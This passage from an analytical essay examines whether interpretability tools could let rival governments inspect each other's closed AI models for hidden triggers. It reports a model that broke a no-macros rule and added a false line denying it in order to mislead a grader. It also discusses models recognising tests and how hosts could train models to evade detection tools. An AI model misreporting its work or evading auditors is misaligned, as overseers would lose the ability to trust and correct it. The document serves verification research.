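of transcripts. In Anthropic's internal coding work, the tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. Ten of the 16 evaluations exceeded 5%, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

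Nobody can check these figures against what the model "really" believed, but they moved in the expected direction. Making test prompts more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged, and steering the model towards recognising a test raised them. The figures can also be too low. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the tool detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognises a fifth of them.

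Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a single incident from training. The model was told to do a task without macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. In descriptions of the model's activations, the line appears as a way to mislead a grader. A careful reader could have caught the false statement from the code alone, but the activations added evidence about the motive.

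Such evidence is easy to misread. In a test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The description of its activations referred to deception, but only as the model gave its answer. Circuit tracing showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. An inspector from a rival country who saw only the description might have taken it as proof of bad intent.

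The best example of a fault that nobody planted came from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool showed that the model was already treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and even before the word "vodka", the only word that might have suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

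### From planted objectives to learned ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than ones a model picks up in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its activations. A further experiment shows how strong that trace can be. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives such as promoting an imaginary dessert brand. The researchers removed whatever a dictionary shared with other models could explain, leaving

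r = h − Dz,

and trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder r. The feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. They ranked the features by comparing texts in which the model pursued the objective with texts in which it didn't, though, and an inspector who had such texts would already know most of the answer.

Interpretability tools did much worse on behaviour that had not been planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI searched ordinary transcripts for surprising behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake, and changed the prompt to see what caused it. Other AI auditors then had to predict whether a given change would make the behaviour go away. An activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder had all helped in earlier games with planted behaviour, but here they gave the auditors no advantage over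 reading transcripts.

The tools usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the connection between them. Most of these behaviours were simple, and a scheme to fool a grader might leave clearer signs. Even so, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in system cards don't show what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone.

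The auditors in most games also knew that there was something to find, which an inspector would not know. When hidden objectives are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of accusations. As an invented example, suppose 2 models in 100 have a hidden objective, and an inspection catches half of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 1 model with a hidden objective and about 10 without one, so about ten in eleven accusations would be false, and each false accusation could start a dispute between rival governments.

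Developers can make a model's internals misleading, but apart from AISI's red team, the hosts in these experiments did little to make the auditors' tools fail. Anthropic also gave its auditors things a rival might refuse, including weights for building the tools and training data for checking suspicions. The researchers could only guess that bad data explained the Russian answers until they could search that data.

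## Inspecting a rival's closed model under an agreement

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's closed AI models. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their presidents ended the September 2026 summit without any formal AI agreement. But researchers have proposed most of the parts an inspection would need, and a few already exist.

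Suppose the United States and China promise not to release any frontier model with a hidden trigger, such as a secret phrase that makes it put security holes in the code it writes. Chinese inspectors then visit an American company, the host, to check its newest closed model. American inspectors have the same right in China.

Querying the model would not be enough to rule out a hidden trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible triggers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues more generally that black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately and may be misled by a model that behaves well on the inputs they happen to try. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, retrain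 a copy to bring out hidden abilities, and look for the internal cause of a behaviour.

### Defining the promise

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed plan for checking AI agreements. It covers rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, and activations count as data if the parties want to include them. The plan could therefore cover a promise about a model's internals, but the absence of hidden triggers is not yet measurable.

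The governments might agree, for example, that inspectors will plant triggers in copies of the model, train a probe to recognise them by an agreed recipe, and apply the probe to the released version, which must score below a set threshold. Anyone with access could check whether it does. But a model could pass and still have a trigger unlike any of the planted ones. Baker and colleagues warn that keeping a simpler promise may not achieve its goal either, since a limit on the number of operations in training doesn't guarantee a harmless model. They leave writing good rules to others.

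### Confirming that the model shown is the model in use

A dishonest host could show the inspectors a clean copy of the model and give its customers a different one. Hash functions, which have existed for decades, are part of the remedy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single weight changes but reveals nothing useful about the weights. The host would hand over the fingerprint before the visit, and the inspectors would check that the model they test matches it.

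They would also have to link the fingerprint to the answers customers receive. Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips produce signed certificates recording which model generated which output. A limited version is already available as open-source software, but a complete version, in which the host could not delete unfavorable certificates, is only an outline.

If the inspectors don't trust the host's chips, they could rerun a random sample of real answers on chips they do trust. When a host secretly uses another model for a share q of its answers and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

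1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the host uses a tampered model for 1% of answers, checking a random sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the host uses it for only one answer in a million, perhaps for a single foreign ministry, the chance falls to 0.03%. The sample also has to come from records the host can't edit, such as those made by a device that copies the data travelling between chips. Someone still has to design such devices for AI data centres or find existing ones that are suitable. Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences when comparing results, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware.

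### Reading activations without taking the weights

Letting inspectors take recorded activations home would come close to giving them the model. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get another list, y = Wx. Suppose W has two rows, (2, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which is the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), which is the second, so two recordings reveal the whole matrix. In a model whose lists have 16,000 numbers, about 16,000 suitable tokens, the length of a 12,000-word short story, would be enough to recover each matrix. The activations therefore have to stay in a protected place while the tools analyze them.

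One option is secure hardware with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties give encrypted data to a chip that will use it only in a program both have approved. The host would supply the weights, and the inspectors would supply their tests. The chip would run the program and sign the result, and neither side would see the other's data. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this. Britain's AISI has piloted the technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations, so this option has gone further in practice than most.

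The pilot involved parties that were not trying to break into each other's systems. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion. The Chinese inspectors would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and American inspectors in China might have to trust one designed by Huawei. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

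Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host shows that a model with a given fingerprint produced a certain result, without revealing the weights. That result could be a probe's score, since computing it adds only one multiplication to the end of the calculation. But these proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100,000 test texts would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years on one machine. The host could divide the work among many machines, and newer systems may be faster, but frontier models are much larger.

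The third option is supervised access on the host's premises, which Baker and colleagues call a "trusted cluster". The inspectors bring and operate their own computers, while the host controls the room, blocks cables and radio signals, watches the inspectors work and searches them when they leave. This assures the inspectors that nobody has rigged the machines and the host that only an agreed amount of information gets out. To reassure the host about hidden transmitters, the inspectors could bring two identical sets of machines and let the host choose one to take apart.

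Supervised access looks like the best choice for rival states, because each side relies mainly on precautions it takes itself. The cluster could also be small. About 38 chips could hold even Kimi K3.1 Pro, though training interpretability tools on such a model would take more chips. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for two rival governments. The host would probably insist on destroying the machines' storage afterwards, because it would have held the host's weights, and the inspectors then couldn't check it for tampering.

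### Running the tools

A probe works only on the model it was trained for, so the inspectors would have to bring the training code and examples and train the probe inside the protected room. Both sides would need to check the code beforehand because a tampered library can easily hide a feature.

The inspectors would also need to know whether the probe works on this particular model. They could plant several triggers in copies of it, then count how many the probe finds and how often it flags copies that had harmless extra training. The host would have to allow this retraining and either supply the chips or let the inspectors bring them.

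Deciding how much the host may know about the tests is harder. If it sees them in advance, it can check that they won't extract its secrets, but it can also train the model to pass. Baker and colleagues note that a host could accept secret tests if it knew that only a "pass" or "fail" would leave the room. For interpretability, the two sides could agree on the kind of tool and the form of the answer, and the inspectors could choose their test texts at random after receiving the fingerprint. The host could then no longer adapt the model to those texts, though it could still have trained the model against that kind of tool months earlier.

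A fixed test also rules out much of what has made interpretability useful. The people who found hidden objectives in auditing games followed one clue to the next instead of running a checklist agreed in advance. But human inspectors who explored this way would learn far more than whether the model has a trigger. Baker and colleagues mention AI agents as an alternative. An agent could explore freely inside the room, report one word, and never leave the room. Both governments would have to trust the agent, though, and an American one would hardly be neutral when Americans are the hosts. An open-weight agent that both sides had tested might be acceptable, if it were good enough.

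### Reporting only the answer

A pass or fail answer contains one bit of information. Copying a model with 671 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take about 5.4 trillion such answers, so inspectors could run a million tests and still be unable to copy the weights. But a single answer can reveal a secret that no host would want to share with a rival, such as whether the model can explain how to attack the rival's power grid. The governments must therefore agree on the questions as well as on the length of the reply.

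Limiting the output is technically the easiest step, since both sides can read a program that prints one word. It is less clear what they should do if the word is "fail". Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the computing cluster or partial penalties. The investigation or the more intrusive checks would require the host to reveal some of the information that the one-word answer was meant to protect.

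### What checks on chips can do without looking inside

The RAND plan uses six kinds of evidence, and interpretability is not among them. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors for physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. All six mostly reveal what a company did with its chips, which is enough to verify many promises.

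A data centre with 100,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each uses 150 megawatts. If the work the company has declared should need only 120 megawatts, the company would have to explain the other 30, which could run 20,000 chips. Planting a trigger in a finished model might take 100 chips for a few days. Those chips would draw 0.15 megawatts, a thousandth of the total, and no meter would pick that out. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly for this reason.

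| Promise | Checks on chips and power | Testing outputs | Examining or retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nothing above an agreed size | Main method | Little use | Little use |
| Pause development | Main method | Little use | Little use |
| Release a model only after danger tests | Show whether it is in wide use | Main method | Helps if the model hides its abilities |
| Remove dangerous knowledge, not just access to it | No use | May miss what the model refuses to say | Retraining a copy may bring the knowledge back |
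| No hidden triggers | No use | Works only if testers guess the trigger | Might work |
| No good behaviour put on for tests | No use | Unreliable, since the model may recognise the test | Might work |

Only the last two promises in the table require interpretability to check. Inspectors also need access to the weights to check that dangerous knowledge has been removed, but they can do so by retraining a copy, without understanding the model's features.

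Even a hidden trigger may leave other evidence, because somebody has to plant it and that person might tell an inspector. Interviews and stolen plans can't reveal a fault that nobody at the company knows about, such as an unwanted objective the model picked up during ordinary training, so interpretability has no substitute in those cases.

Internal inspection is also of little use without checks on chips, because a host can let inspectors examine its official model for as long as they like while keeping a second one in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. If inspectors detect 90% of the forbidden models they are shown but only 40% of secret data centres, a cheater will build a secret data centre, and the real detection rate is 40%. Chip checks can work without internal inspection, so it would make sense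 for governments to start with them.

### Nuclear precedents

Inspectors have worked inside a rival's secret facilities before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans did not ratify it, partly because they doubted they could measure Soviet tests well enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, one in Nevada and one in what is now Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and scientists estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where rivals'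 joint work on verification helped advance arms control.

The scientists tested the measurements on real explosions before the governments agreed to rely on them. The United States and China could follow the same order, practising an inspection on an old closed model, or on an open-weight one that both treat as secret for the exercise, before they agree to rely on inspections.

The scientists were measuring something much simpler than a language model, though. An explosion has a size in kilotons, and the physics is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Unlike an explosion, a language model might also behave differently because a foreigner is watching.

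Information barriers are a closer match for the rest of the procedure. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector measured the container's radiation, and a computer checked whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and exceeded an agreed mass. The inspectors saw only a red or green light. Britain and Norway later built a similar barrier together.

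The host of a warhead inspection fears that the box records too much, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light. An AI inspection has the same difficulty. Nuclear engineers could test their box on a known piece of plutonium, because plutonium emits gamma rays of known energies wherever it comes from, but there is no standard sample of a hidden trigger, and features can differ between two dictionaries trained on the same model. A warhead also stays the same after the inspectors leave, but a company can replace its model overnight, so an AI inspection would need the fingerprint check to continue for as long as the model is in use. Even with the advantages of inspecting warheads, no arms treaty has put information barriers into routine use on them.

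### How often a failed test would be right

Suppose the governments inspect 1,000 models and 5% of them, or 50, break the rule. A test that catches 90% of violations flags 45 of those. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 compliant models, it accuses another 95. The chance that a flagged model really breaks the rule is

45 / (45 + 95) = 32%.

If the test wrongly flags only 1% of the 950 compliant models, it produces an average of 9.5 false accusations alongside 45 correct ones, and the chance that an accusation is correct rises to 45 / 54.5 = 83%. For an agreement between rivals, reducing false alarms does more to make accusations credible than catching the few violations the test still misses would.

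The table also includes a weaker test that catches 15% of violations. The best tool had roughly that success rate on Anthropic's model with a hidden objective when the auditor had no access to the training data.

| Violations caught | Compliant models flagged | Chance that a flagged model breaks the rule | Chance that a cleared model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
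| 15% | 10% | 7% | 4.7% |
| 15% | 1% | 44% | 4.3% |

Before any inspection, each model had a 5% chance of breaking the rule. Passing the weak test lowers that chance only to 4.7% or 4.3%, so a clean result is almost no evidence of compliance. Passing the strong test lowers it to about 0.5%.

A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If inspectors accused only models that failed both tests, each with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, they would flag 40.5 violators and 9.5 compliant models, and 81% of the accusations would be right. Two interpretability tools may well make the same mistakes, however, so it would be safer to combine a probe with a different kind of test, such as a search of the training data.

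The false-alarm rate is hard to measure. To be fairly sure that a test flags fewer than 1% of compliant models, researchers would need to run it on about 300 of them without a false alarm. Even a test that flagged 1% would have a 5% chance of passing all 300. There are not 300 frontier models. Researchers could add variants of open-weight models to reach that number, but a rate measured on them may not hold for the model being inspected.

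### Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, the closest thing so far to an inspection between rivals. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, so it had only black-box access. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

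Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. On questions designed to provoke false claims, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, but reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped too readily with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

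The results also show how a friendly test can go wrong. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models were about as robust as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Some of the prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's own models, which made the comparison uneven. OpenAI explained both problems and told readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. An inspector who could report only "fail" to a rival government could not explain such problems.

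The companies later tried to make the arrangement formal. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement in 2026, and early accounts of the talks appeared that September, after The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, accessed through a programming interface, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The deal reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped it for reasons that are not public, according to Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

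Ehsan suggests some possible reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could train a cheaper model on its answers. A written warning from a competitor also creates legal risk, because a company that releases the model anyway can no longer say it did not know. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". Governments would face a similar political problem, because once a Chinese inspection had flagged an American model, Washington would have to restrict it or defend it.

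These two companies are in the same city and under the same laws, but they did not complete an agreement that would have required sharing much less than activations. That is discouraging, but nobody outside knows why the deal failed, so it doesn't show that such deals are impossible. The companies had already tested each other once without such an agreement. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI has since given Goodfire internal access, but Goodfire is a contractor OpenAI chose, which a foreign inspector would not be.

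### Objections and replies

Interpretability tools are currently too weak for a failed test to justify a penalty, though it could reasonably start an investigation. At present detection rates, an inspection would clear most violators and accuse more innocent models than guilty ones. Repeated inspections might still deter cheating, but a tool that misses a trigger once will probably miss it again. Ten inspections with a 15% chance of detection each would catch a cheater with a probability of 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80% only if their results were independent. Repetition also produces more false alarms. Under the same assumption, an honest host facing a 10% false-alarm rate per inspection would have a 65% chance of at least one accusation in ten inspections.

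Baker and colleagues, who support verification, accept that inspection itself could do damage by leaking secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating power in whoever runs it. Limiting inspection to very large models and one-word answers reduces these risks, but a state could still use inspections mainly to learn about its rival. That risk is greater for internal inspection than for power meters, because more of what the inspectors handle is worth stealing.

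The sceptics' most practical point is that a determined cheater can train a model to defeat any known tool. The procedure above does not prevent this. The inspectors could search the training records for signs of such training if the host provided them, and could keep some tools secret if the host accepted tests it had not seen.

A host has much less reason to cheat when it doesn't know about the fault. If an American model had learned to evade its operators, the company would want to find out just as much as the Chinese inspectors would. It would have little to gain from deceiving them beforehand, and might provide the training data and retraining access that have determined whether inspections succeed in experiments. The agreement would need to let a company correct such a fault without penalty, because otherwise the company would have a reason to stop looking.
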